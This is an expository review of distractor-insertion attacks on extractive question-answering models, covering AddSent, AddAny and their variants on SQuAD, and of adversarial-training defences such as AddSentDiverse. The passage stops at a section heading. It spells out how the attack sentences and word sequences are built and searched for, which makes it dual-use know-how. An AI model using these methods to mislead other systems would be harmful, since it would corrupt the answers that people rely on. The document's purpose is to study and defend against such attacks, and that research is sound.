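# Training question-answering models to resist inserted distracting text, and whether the defence transfers

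## Reading-comprehension models and the attack by inserted sentences

In extractive reading comprehension, a system answers a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage, usually a paragraph from an encyclopedia or a newspaper. Researchers in natural language processing took up the task as a test of machine reading, partly because it is easy to score. By 2017 the best systems were within seven points of human scores on the main benchmark.

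Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to each passage a single sentence that resembled the question without answering it, and the average score of sixteen published systems fell by more than half. An insertion attack adds text, called the distractor, to a passage so that a model errs although the correct answer has not changed. The obvious defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples labelled with the correct answers. Diversified adversarial training also varies features of the distractor, such as its position and its fake answer, so that the model cannot succeed by recognising one kind of sentence. It is much less clear how well either defence works outside the conditions of its training data. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used models that later systems have overtaken,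 so the year and the model matter when interpreting the results.

### SQuAD and its two scores

Jia and Liang used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 23,215 paragraphs in 536 Wikipedia articles. They paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A system gets no list of options, so it has to choose among all the spans in the paragraph. At least two more people marked an answer to each question set aside for evaluation, so a system's answer can be scored against several acceptable versions.

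The dataset comes with two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the accepted answers. F1 gives partial credit for word overlap. It combines precision (the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the prediction):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

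Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system predicts "monsoon trough". The exact-match score is 0. Precision is 1 because both predicted words are in the accepted answer. The scorer ignores "the", so the prediction contains two of the answer's four remaining words and recall is 0.5. F1 is therefore about 0.67. For each question, the scorer takes the highest F1 across the accepted answers. It then averages these scores over all questions and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

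The trough example comes from the human annotators. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one annotator's answers as predictions against the others', which gave 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches were of this harmless kind, where one person included a phrase that another left out. This is a good reason to prefer F1 for comparing models with people, and Jia and Liang used it throughout.

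### Why matching words works so well

The instructions told the crowdworkers to put questions in their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting, but the questions still share much of their wording with the paragraphs. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) found the sentence in each SQuAD paragraph that shares the most words with the question, after reducing words to their stems and dropping very common ones. That sentence contained the answer in 76.3% of cases. A random pick would succeed roughly one time in five, since the paragraphs average about five sentences. *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension* (2018) puts the figure for the most similar sentence at about 80%.

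Word overlap is therefore a good guide in SQuAD, but it is also a superficial cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without bearing on what the passage says. The expected type of answer is another such cue. For example, one paragraph in the dataset is about hackers who targeted Sony Pictures in November 2014, and the question asks when they got into the company's e-mail. The paragraph contains only one date, so a system that has learned to answer "when" with a date can answer correctly without using the rest of the question. If there were several dates, matching "hackers" and "Sony" would pick out the right sentence.

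In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) combined the two cues into one heuristic, which is to choose a span of the right type close to important words of the question. Asked when building work took place on St. Kazimierz Church, a system using this heuristic finds the date range next to the church's name without having to connect that sentence to the earlier one about building activity. They then gave a plain recurrent network one extra input, a flag on each passage word that also occurs in the question, and its F1 on SQuAD's development set rose from 58.2 to 71.8. Their finished system, FastQA, scored 77.1 on the test set, close to the 77.3 of the much more elaborate BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow).

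None of this proves that models use the heuristic, since a careful reader would also get these questions right. The models' errors are better evidence. Weissenborn and colleagues inspected 55 of FastQA's mistakes by hand and attributed 35 to simply applying the heuristic, which also accounted for 44 of the 50 correct answers they checked. Sugawara and colleagues found that BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 when the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer and 66.4 when it did not. Given only the first four words of each question, BiDAF still scored 44.6, compared with 77.2 given the whole question.

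A year after the insertion attacks, Stanford researchers Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) tested the same weakness in a different way. In *Know What You Don't Know*, they added more than 50,000 questions to SQuAD that look answerable from the paragraph but are not. A strong system that scored 86 F1 on the original dataset scored 66 on the new version.

Larger models rely less on word overlap, but they still rely on it. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, asked models whether a passage answers a question when the two share many words. The overlap suggests that it does, but some of the passages did not answer the question. The base version of ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model released in 2020, scored 37 points higher when the passage answered the question than when it did not. For the large version, the difference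 was 18 points.

### Overstability and adversarial accuracy

Attacks on machine-learning models first became well known in image recognition, where they exploit nearly the opposite fault. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the classic case, in which faint noise, invisible to a person, makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The classifier is oversensitive, because its output changes in response to noise that doesn't alter what the picture shows.

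The analogous attack on text would be to paraphrase the passage, but automatic paraphrase is unreliable because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang instead exploited these changes in meaning. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ by two words but concern different people and different years. A model that treats the second sentence as an answer to a question about Tesla is overstable, meaning that it fails to detect when a small change in wording has changed the meaning. Edits that preserve meaning do far less harm. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tested models on SQuAD passages as revised by Wikipedia's editors, and the largest relative loss of F1 among models of the type then usual for span selection was 3.06%.

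To measure the effect, Jia and Liang started from ordinary accuracy. Let D be a set of test examples, each with a passage p, a question q and a correct answer a. Let f be the model, and let v be the F1 of the model's answer on one example. Ordinary accuracy is the average

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

An adversary A is a procedure that takes an example, and in some versions the model too, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

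Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

The number is meaningful only if the altered example is valid, meaning that a person would still judge the recorded answer correct, and is close in some sense to the original. An insertion attack leaves the question and answer unchanged and turns the passage p into p + s, where s is the distractor, so the example is valid if s does not contradict the correct answer. They did not define closeness formally. They put s at the end of the passage because in the middle it might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to, and at the start it would displace the topic sentence, though they called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

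### AddSent, AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddSent, the main attack, builds its distractor from the question in four steps. The worked example is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question's meaning. The program swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a space of word vectors, where words used in similar contexts lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the question now asks which NBC division handles foreign television distribution. If no word changes, the program gives up and returns the original example.
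2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each by hand. Here the type is a proper noun, and the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, with the help of about fifty hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
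4. Have people repair it. Five crowdworkers each edit the raw sentence independently, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The fourth step requires querying the model a handful of times, but only to see its final answers. AddOneSent needs no access to the model. It adds one of the approved sentences at random, so every model is tested with the same distractor. AddSent itself runs a new search for each model, whereas a file of finished AddSent examples is a fixed test set. Sugawara and colleagues' own BiDAF model scored 50.4 F1 on 3,560 ready-made AddSent examples, compared with the 34.3 that Jia and Liang reported for the attack itself. The two BiDAF models were not identical, but most of the difference is probably because averaging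 over finished examples is milder than taking the worst result from up to five sentences for each question.

AddAny searches for a sequence of ten words, grammatical or not, that makes a particular model answer incorrectly. It starts with ten words chosen at random from the thousand most common in a standard corpus of English. It then goes through the ten positions in random order, and at each one tries twenty more random common words and every word of the question. For each candidate, it uses the model's full probability distribution over possible answers to calculate the expected F1, which is the average of the answers' F1 scores weighted by their probabilities. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1. The search stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with the correct one. Otherwise it runs for up to six rounds, and after three unsuccessful rounds it starts four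 more random sequences alongside the first.

AddAny uses the model's answer probabilities because most single-word changes leave the top answer unchanged, so the search can't use that answer to tell which changes help. The expected F1, calculated from those probabilities, shifts slightly with each change. AddAny therefore needs access to the model's probabilities, and it can take thousands of queries for one example. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words and needs the same access. Both are usually called black-box attacks because the attacker sees only the model's outputs, whereas a white-box attacker can also see its parameters or gradients.

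### The results of 2017

Jia and Liang ran the attacks on 1,000 random examples from SQuAD's development set. They designed the attacks using two architectures, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines several trained copies. The single models scored as follows.

| Attack | Distractor | Access to the model | Match-LSTM, F1 | BiDAF, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
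| None | None | None | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence at random | None | 39.0 | 45.7 |
| AddSent | The most harmful approved sentence | Answers to a few queries | 27.3 | 34.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 38.9 | 41.7 |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 7.6 | 4.8 |

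AddSent cut the average F1 of the four systems from 75.7 to 31.3, and AddAny cut it to 6.7. AddSent also lowered the scores of twelve other published systems that Jia and Liang had not used while designing it. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Even the system that scored highest under attack, a single model called Mnemonic Reader, dropped from 78.5 to 46.6.

A drop of this size is meaningful because the distractors misled people much less. Crowdworkers who answered the same questions scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages and 89.2 under AddOneSent, while the four main models lost between 30 and 34 points on that attack. People scored lower under AddSent, at 79.5, but that figure is hard to interpret because AddSent takes the worst result over up to five versions of each question. When five groups of people answer one question, at least one group may get it wrong even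 if the passage is unaltered. Only 27.3% of the people's new errors under AddSent came from the distractor. Jia and Liang also read 100 cases in which the BiDAF ensemble had failed under AddSent, and found one distractor that could pass for an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found none among 100 AddAny failures, though nobody tested people on AddAny.

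The models' errors, by contrast, came mostly from the distractor. Jia and Liang examined questions that the four main models had answered exactly right before AddSent and wrong after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the new answer lay in the distractor. BiDAF occasionally marked an absurdly long span because it picks the start and end of an answer separately and had placed only the end in the distractor. Sugawara and colleagues later removed every sentence from attacked passages except the one most like the question. Where that sentence held the answer, BiDAF's F1 rose from 58.2 to 81.1. The same cut on ordinary SQuAD passages raised its F1 by about two points.

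When the BiDAF ensemble withstood the attack, a run of four words from the question appeared verbatim in the original passage 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when it failed. The questions it withstood were also shorter, with 32.7% having eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it failed. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, which can remove most of the inserted sentence's resemblance to a short question but leaves many matching words when the question is long. One would expect both patterns if the models were weighing word matches in the original passage against those in the inserted sentence.

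Word overlap cannot be the whole explanation, though. AddCommon does not deliberately use the question's words, but it still lowered the four models' average score to 46.1. Other words can therefore mislead these models too, at least when they are chosen by a search over thousands of queries. The average fell further, to 6.7, when AddAny also drew on the question's words, which suggests how much those words add to the attack.

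Newer models are more robust to inserted sentences but still lose accuracy. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained the base version of ELECTRA on SQuAD without any defence and measured 85.46 exact match on ordinary questions and 68.90 on AddSent examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports results for Meta's Llama 3 language models, which have up to 405 billion parameters, on Jia and Liang's examples and on a second adversarial version of SQuAD. Scores were substantially lower than on ordinary SQuAD, both before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The problem also affects systems that answer from retrieved documents. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) found that adding distracting documents consistently lowered a language model's accuracy.

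### Measuring what a defence recovers

Raw scores make defences hard to compare, because models start from different levels and attacks differ in strength. A more useful measure is the share of the gap closed, which is the defended model's gain under attack divided by the undefended model's loss under the same attack. In an invented example, a model scores 80 F1 on ordinary passages and 40 under some attack. After adversarial training it scores 70 under the same attack, regaining 30 of the 40 points lost, so the defence has closed 75% of the gap. If the distractor is moved to the front of the passage, and the undefended model again scores 40 while the defended one scores 44, the same defence has closed 10% of the gap.

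The measure doesn't cover ordinary passages, so the defended model's score on those has to be reported beside it. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh combine the two scores in one figure. They report closing 94.9% of the gap with their best defence, meaning that the difference between a model's ordinary and attacked scores shrank from 16.56 points to 0.84. A defence could shrink that difference simply by making the model worse on ordinary passages. Both of their scores rose, however, and the attacked score rose by 20.99 points, more than the original loss, so by the definition above the defence closed about 127% of the gap. A figure over 100% ought to raise suspicion. They describe training on AddSent examples together with 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the number in SQuAD's development set. If those are the same questions, the model was trained on the questions used to test it, and the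 result is no evidence of robustness.

The word "transfer" causes confusion because the literature applies it to both attacks and defences. An attack transfers when a distractor made to mislead one model also misleads another, as Jia and Liang's often did. This shows that the second model is vulnerable, but not whether a defence works. A defence transfers across attacks when it protects against kinds of inserted text absent from its training data, such as AddAny's word salad for a model trained only on grammatical sentences. It transfers across datasets when it protects the model on passages and questions from a dataset not used to train the defence, for example news articles after training on Wikipedia. A defence may transfer in one way but not the other. For example, a model could learn to ignore AddSent-style sentences in any dataset and remain vulnerable to other kinds of inserted text.

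The model that Jia and Liang retrained on AddSent-style examples resisted AddSent but hardly resisted a variant that used different fake answers and put the distractor at the front, so there was reason from the start to doubt that the defence would transfer. Training on more varied distractors might make a model rely less on superficial cues, or it might only teach the model to recognise a wider range of distractors. It is also unclear whether the protection holds against other insertion attacks and on other datasets, and what an experiment would have to show to establish that it does.

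## Experiments that vary where the distractor stands and what it says

### Retraining BiDAF in 2017

Jia and Liang built their training data with only the automatic steps of AddSent, which sometimes produce ungrammatical sentences, because paying people to fix a distractor for every SQuAD training question would have cost too much. They added the examples with distractors to the original training set and trained BiDAF from scratch on the combination. As a control, they trained a second BiDAF on the original set alone.

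The retrained model scored 70.4 F1 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for the control, so the defence recovered 87% of the points the control lost to the distracting text. On ordinary passages, the retrained model scored only 0.7 points lower than the control (75.1 against 75.8). People had corrected the grammar of the distracting sentences used in the test, so the model can't simply have learned to avoid bad grammar.

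Jia and Liang then modified the attack to create AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the front of the passage instead of the end and uses a different list of fake answers. For example, a fake person is "Charles Babbage" where AddSent has "Jeff Dean". Neither change should matter to a model that compares the meaning of the distractor with that of the question. On AddSentMod, however, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the control 34.3, so the defence closed only 12% of the gap.

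The training data contained two new superficial cues that could explain this. The distractor was always the last sentence of an attacked passage, so the last sentence of those passages never held the correct answer. And because AddSent's list of fake answers is short, the same few names kept appearing in distractors. Jia and Liang suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. It can't have ignored every last sentence, because some ordinary questions have their answers there and its score on ordinary passages barely fell. More likely, it avoided taking answers from a last sentence that resembled the question or contained a familiar fake answer. AddSentMod changes both the position and the fake answers, so the experiment couldn't show how much each cue contributed.

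Later work showed how readily models learn to rely on sentence position. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models on only the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. BiDAF then scored 72.9 F1 on test questions with answers in the first sentence and 4.3 on the rest. BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018, scored 85.8 and 12.1. The smaller training set doesn't explain the low scores, since BERT scored 85.1 on the whole test set after training on a random sample of the same size, but 37.5 after training on first-sentence answers. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the biased training passages so that the answers appeared in different positions, BERT's overall score recovered to 81.9. BERT trained on all of SQuAD did equally well on both groups of questions. Ordinary SQuAD therefore doesn't seem to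 teach a strong preference for any position, but training data in which one position is always right or always wrong can.

### How AddSentDiverse varies the distractor

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both cues from the training data. Their generator, AddSentDiverse, alters the question and forms the distractor sentence as AddSent does, but chooses its position and fake answer differently.

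It puts the distractor at a random place in the passage. To see why this helps, suppose that a passage has n sentences and that the answer is in sentence X, counting from the front. Adding a distractor at the end leaves X unchanged but moves the answer sentence one place further from the back, so the last sentence never contains the answer. Adding the distractor at the front does the same to the first sentence. With random placement, the distractor can go into any of n + 1 places, X of which come before the answer sentence. If every place is equally likely,

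P(the answer sentence moves back one place) = X / (n + 1)

When a distractor is inserted at random into a five-sentence passage, an answer in the first sentence stays in the first sentence five times out of six, and an answer in the last sentence stays in the last sentence just as often. If answers are spread evenly over the n original sentences, they are also spread evenly over the n + 1 sentences afterwards. SQuAD's answers are spread unevenly, with about a third in the first sentence by Ko and colleagues' count. But Wang and Bansal plotted the distribution before and after random insertion and found almost no change, so position is nearly useless for picking out the distractor.

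Wang and Bansal collected all the answers in SQuAD's training set and labelled each by type, such as person or location. To create a fake answer, the program randomly picks a different answer of the same type as the correct one. AddSent uses "Chicago" as the fake answer for any location, whereas AddSentDiverse can use any place that answers another SQuAD question. This makes it hard for the model to memorise the fake answers. Rejecting them by name would also lead to mistakes, because each one is the correct answer to another question in the training data. For the question "In what country is Normandy located?", one distractor is "D-Day is located in the country of Sri Lanka."

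They then added a random selection of the attacked examples to SQuAD, enough to make up 20% of the combined training set. Jia and Liang's share was close to half, because they had generated one attacked example for each original. It isn't clear how much the share matters. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tried shares from 10% to 50% on the small version of ELECTRA. Exact match on AddSent was highest at 20%, at 66.57, and was 45.62 at 50%, below the undefended model's 53.99. These figures are doubtful because their training and test questions may overlap, and BiDAF performed well with a share of about half in 2017.

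### Scores on five test sets

Wang and Bansal used BiDAF with a self-attention layer and ELMo word vectors, which depend on the surrounding sentence. In January 2018 this was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. They trained it on SQuAD alone, on SQuAD with AddSent examples, and on SQuAD with AddSentDiverse examples. Attacked examples made up 20% of each of the last two training sets.

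They measured each version's F1 score on ordinary passages and on four forms of the attack, AddSent and three variants. AddSentPrepend moves AddSent's distractor to the front, AddSentRandom puts it at a random place, and AddSentMod both moves it to the front and changes the fake answers. The variants keep AddSent's worst-case scoring.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
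|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The undefended model lost between 42 and 45 points on every attack, so the distractor's position and fake answer made little difference to it. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, found that position also made little difference to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, when the distractor repeated the correct answer in an irrelevant sentence. Without a defence, RoBERTa scored 66.5 F1 with the distractor at the front, 67.8 at the end and 68.9 at a random place.

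After training on AddSent examples, the model scored 27.6 points lower on AddSentPrepend than on AddSent, although the two attacks differ only in where they put the distractor. Changing the fake answers as well lowered the score by another 5.1 points. This repeats the 2017 result on a much stronger model, with the defence closing 88% of the gap on AddSent and 11% on AddSentMod. Wang and Bansal also found that 77.0% of the model's wrong answers on AddSentRandom came from the distractor, so the same kind of sentence still misled the model when it appeared somewhere else.

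The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four attacks and closed between 80% and 83% of the gap on each. It scored 1.2 points lower than the undefended model on ordinary passages. On AddSent itself, it scored 2.6 points lower than the model trained on AddSent examples, presumably because it could no longer benefit from discounting the last sentence. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report a similar drop. When they added distractors with paraphrases, swapped names, negations and misleading numbers to the AddSent training data for the base version of ELECTRA, exact match on AddSent fell from 88.43 to 86.12. The higher score may depend partly on a cue that only works on AddSent, so such a drop does not show a loss of robustness.

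### Testing placement and fake answers separately

Wang and Bansal trained further versions of the model with the distractor in different places, then tested each version with the distractor at the end (AddSent) and at the front (AddSentPrepend).

| Place of the distractor in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the front |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
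| Middle of the passage | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Last sentence | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Training with the distractor in the first or last sentence protected models well against distractors at that end of the passage, but much less at the other. Switching from last-sentence to random placement in training raised the score by 25.4 points when the test distractor was at the front and lowered it by 3.2 points when it was at the end.

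The result for middle placement is harder to explain by position alone. The model trained with the distractor in the middle can seldom have seen one in the first or last sentence during training, yet it scored over 74 with the distractor at either end. It seems to have learned to recognise something about the distractor sentence itself. The model trained with the distractor at the end probably relied on position instead, because that rule was easier to learn. The last sentence is always in the same place relative to the end of the passage, whereas the middle moves as passages vary in length.

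Wang and Bansal explain the pattern in a similar way. They estimate how suspicious each sentence would look to a model that had learned only the distractor's usual position. Let X and Y now stand for the distractor's position in the training data, counted from the front and from the back. In a passage of n sentences, sentence a then gets the score

P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a)

Wang and Bansal call this sum a probability, but it can exceed 1, so it's better to treat it as a rough ranking. Random placement gives all the sentences nearly equal scores. Middle placement gives lower scores to both ends, which fits the slightly weaker results there for the model trained that way. Wang and Bansal also used the formula to predict that training with the distractor in third place would help slightly more at the end of the passage than at the front, and that training with it in sixth place would help much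 more at the end, because the sixth sentence of a typical attacked passage is at or near the end. The actual differences were 2.7 and 13.3 points. The formula got the direction and rough size right in two cases they built to test it, which is decent evidence that these models learn position from both ends.

Varying the fake answers had a smaller effect. A model trained with AddSent's fixed list of fake answers scored 77.37 on AddSentPrepend, which uses the same list, but 73.65 on AddSentMod, which uses a different one. A model trained with fake answers drawn from SQuAD's training set scored 77.45 and 77.06, respectively.

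In these results, the AddSentMod score rises by 30 points, from 46.85 to 77.06. Roughly 26.8 points come from random placement with the fixed list, and the other 3.4 come from varying the fake answers. The split could be different if the fake answers were varied first, but the paper doesn't report an AddSentMod score for a model trained with varied fake answers at the end of the passage. It also reports only one score per setting and doesn't estimate how much scores would vary between training runs, so the smaller effect is less certain than the larger one.

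Wang and Bansal describe the training sets in the placement experiment as versions of AddSentDiverse, which should mean that the fake answers varied. But the model trained with the distractor last scored 79.54 and 51.96, almost exactly the same as the model trained on ordinary AddSent, which uses fixed fake answers. They may have kept the fake answers fixed here too. If so, the comparison of placements is still valid, since only the placement changed.

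Random placement has also been useful on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) added whole fake documents to it as an attack, and trained models with those documents at random places. Their basic model then scored 37.65 exact match when the fake documents were at random places and 37.72 when they were at the front. *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) also uses random placement, partly so that models can't succeed by always ignoring the first sentence. In its tests, two models did worst with the distractor at the front of each paragraph and a third did worst with random placement, so testing only one position could miss the one where a model does worst.

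Jiang and Bansal also noticed that their method might have introduced a cue. Their fake documents had randomly chosen titles that appeared nowhere else in the text given to the model, so a model could have learned to skip any document with an isolated title. They removed the cue by adding a real document that mentioned each title. Models trained without this precaution did just as well on the corrected test, which suggests that they hadn't been using the cue. Adversarial training made failures under attack less common, but those that remained were of the same kind. Among questions that the basic model answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, 96.3% of the wrong answers overlapped a fake document before adversarial training, and 95.4% did so afterwards.

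### Adding synonyms and antonyms

Varying the distractor's position and fake answer doesn't help a model distinguish the words that AddSent changes from their replacements. Antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" often occur in similar contexts, so their word vectors are very similar. Wang and Bansal therefore gave their model two extra inputs for each word, which indicate whether the other text (the passage for a question word, the question for a passage word) contains a synonym of it and whether it contains an antonym, according to WordNet.

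| Synonym and antonym inputs | Training | Ordinary SQuAD, F1 | AddSent, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| Yes | SQuAD alone | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| No | With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| Yes | With AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

Wang and Bansal claim that the inputs increase robustness only with adversarial training, because ordinary SQuAD contains too few misleading sentences for a model to learn what an antonym implies. The idea is plausible, but the scores on AddSent don't support it. The inputs added 2.15 points without adversarial training and 1.96 with it.

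The inputs helped much less without adversarial training in two respects. On ordinary passages, they added 1.00 point to the defended model's score, recovering most of what it had lost through adversarial training, but made no difference to the undefended model. Under attack, they added about two points to each model's score, which is substantial relative to the defended model's 6.5-point gap between ordinary and attacked passages but small relative to the undefended model's 42.2-point gap.

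A model can also benefit from WordNet without training on attacked examples. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, built WordNet relations into their model's attention layers, which control how information from different words is combined. They trained on ordinary SQuAD and scored 60.1 F1 on AddSent. Replacing those layers with standard ones lowered the AddSent score by 7.8 points, compared with 4.2 on ordinary passages. Some of the difference may come from the design of the layers rather than from WordNet. The AddSent score is also about 19 points below what Wang and Bansal reached with adversarial training, so WordNet looks useful as an addition to that training but not as a replacement for it.

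The "36.5% increase in F1 score" in Wang and Bansal's abstract is a rise of 36.46 points, from 42.45 to 78.91, which is 86% of the starting score. The figure is for AddSent alone, although the abstract attributes it to many types of adversarial evaluation, and it combines the effects of adversarial training and the WordNet inputs. Adversarial training accounts for 34.50 of the points. Without the WordNet inputs, the same training produced similar gains of between 35 and 36 points on each of the other three attacks.

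Wang and Bansal then examined the final model's errors on AddSent. Of these, 88 (63.7%) were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor. In another 46 cases (33.3%), the model answered from the distractor. Most of those distractors either had a changed name or were malformed so that they did answer the question, and errors of the second kind come from a flaw in the test rather than in the model.

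The errors on changed names are more troubling, because AddSent changes names more often than anything else. Jia and Liang had sorted 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by what the distractor changed. The distractor changed a name in 75, used an antonym in 33 and changed a number or date in 17, with some doing more than one of these. Synonym and antonym inputs can do little to stop a model from confusing names such as ABC and NBC.

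### Does the defended model track meaning?

The experiments are good evidence that AddSentDiverse removed two superficial cues. The defended model does about equally well wherever the distractor is placed, and it no longer depends on a short list of fake answers. Wang and Bansal go further and claim that random placement forces the model to tell distractors from real answers "by other, deeper means", meaning that once position is useless, the model has to use the sentence's meaning. This doesn't follow, because other shallow methods were still available.

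All four attacked test sets alter the question and turn it into a statement by the same rules as the training data. The resulting sentences are often odd, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters," which passed human approval in 2017. AddSentDiverse draws its fake answers from other questions, so many of them have nothing to do with the passage, as with Sri Lanka in a passage about Normandy. A model could learn to reject a sentence that closely follows the question's wording but mentions things foreign to the rest of the passage. This would work at any position and with almost any fake answer, and the model wouldn't need to work out whether the sentence answers the question.

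The rule would have to be fairly narrow. Sugawara and colleagues found that in about three quarters of cases the answer is in the sentence most similar to the question, so a model that rejected every close match would do badly on ordinary passages. The defended model lost only 1.2 points on those passages, so it has not learned to reject all similar sentences, but it may have learned to detect AddSent's style.

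The WordNet inputs don't settle the question either. AddSent finds its antonyms in WordNet, and the inputs use WordNet to detect them, so they are unusually well matched to this attack. A model that uses the difference between "domestic" and "foreign" is doing something right, because the difference in meaning is real, but a gain on antonyms that WordNet doesn't list would be more convincing. Changed names were the most common kind of change in Jia and Liang's sample, so they would probably dominate the model's errors even if it handled all changes of meaning equally well.

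Wang and Bansal partly answer this objection by pointing out that a model can't reliably find a randomly placed distractor by its location. They conclude that a high score on AddSentRandom is a better indicator of robustness to attacks on meaning. I think it is better than a high score on AddSent, which a model can get by ignoring the last sentence. The model trained on AddSent examples had this fault, which showed up when it was tested on AddSentRandom. But AddSentRandom is a much weaker test of the model trained on AddSentDiverse, because that training already included randomly placed distractors made by the same rules. Although a low score on AddSentRandom can reveal that a model relies on position, we can't tell from a high score what the model relies on instead.

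One test would be to remove the original answer sentence and insert another that does answer the question but is written with AddSent's rules. A model that follows meaning should use the new sentence, while a model that rejects AddSent's style should ignore it. Maharana and Bansal ran nearly the reverse test, removing the answer sentence and leaving only a distractor, so the correct response was to give no answer. RoBERTa's F1 on this test fell from 77.75 to 70.91 after training on AddSentDiverse. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that the training taught the model to recognise when a sentence doesn't answer the question.

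Wang and Bansal are inconsistent about how far their method extends. In their introduction they describe it as generalizable to similar insertion attacks, but in their conclusion they only hope that it is. The more cautious wording fits their evidence better, since every attack they tested was a version of AddSent.

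## Tests on kinds of inserted text absent from training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested AddSentDiverse on five sets of attacked passages, which included attacks other than versions of AddSent. They made three of the sets themselves. They also built a rival defence that searches during training for text that misleads the model, instead of writing distractors by rule.

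### Five sets of attacked passages

All five sets add text to passages from SQuAD's development set. One passage is about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning objects gave off. The question is which quality of combustion was absent from phlogiston theory, and the correct answer is "Air". BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, answers correctly on the original passage.

- **AddSent** (1,000 questions) is Jia and Liang's attack with grammatical sentences. Here the distractor changes "absent" to "present" and offers "engine" as the fake answer. BERT-base then answers "engine".
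- **AddAny** (1,000 questions) is their search for a harmful sequence of ten words. The distractor is "theory ? absent ? week ran we absent absent chief", and BERT-base answers "buoyancy", a word from the end of the original passage.
- **AddAnyExtend** (2,600 questions) runs the same search with a larger vocabulary, which includes words from the passage. In this example it could also use "coal" or "iron".
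- **AddAnsCtx** (10,000 questions) copies the sentence that contains the answer and deletes the answer from it. The distractor begins "did not play a role in phlogiston theory", with "Air" missing from the front. BERT-base again answers "buoyancy".
- **AddNegAns** (5,000 questions) turns the answer sentence into a negative statement about a fake answer. If the passage contained "I like this book", the distractor would be "I do not like this movie".

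AddSentDiverse builds its training distractors from the question, as AddSent does. AddAny also relies heavily on the question's words, though its text need not be grammatical. AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns start from the answer sentence instead, so their distractors have the least in common with those used to train the defended model.

### Where AddSentDiverse helps

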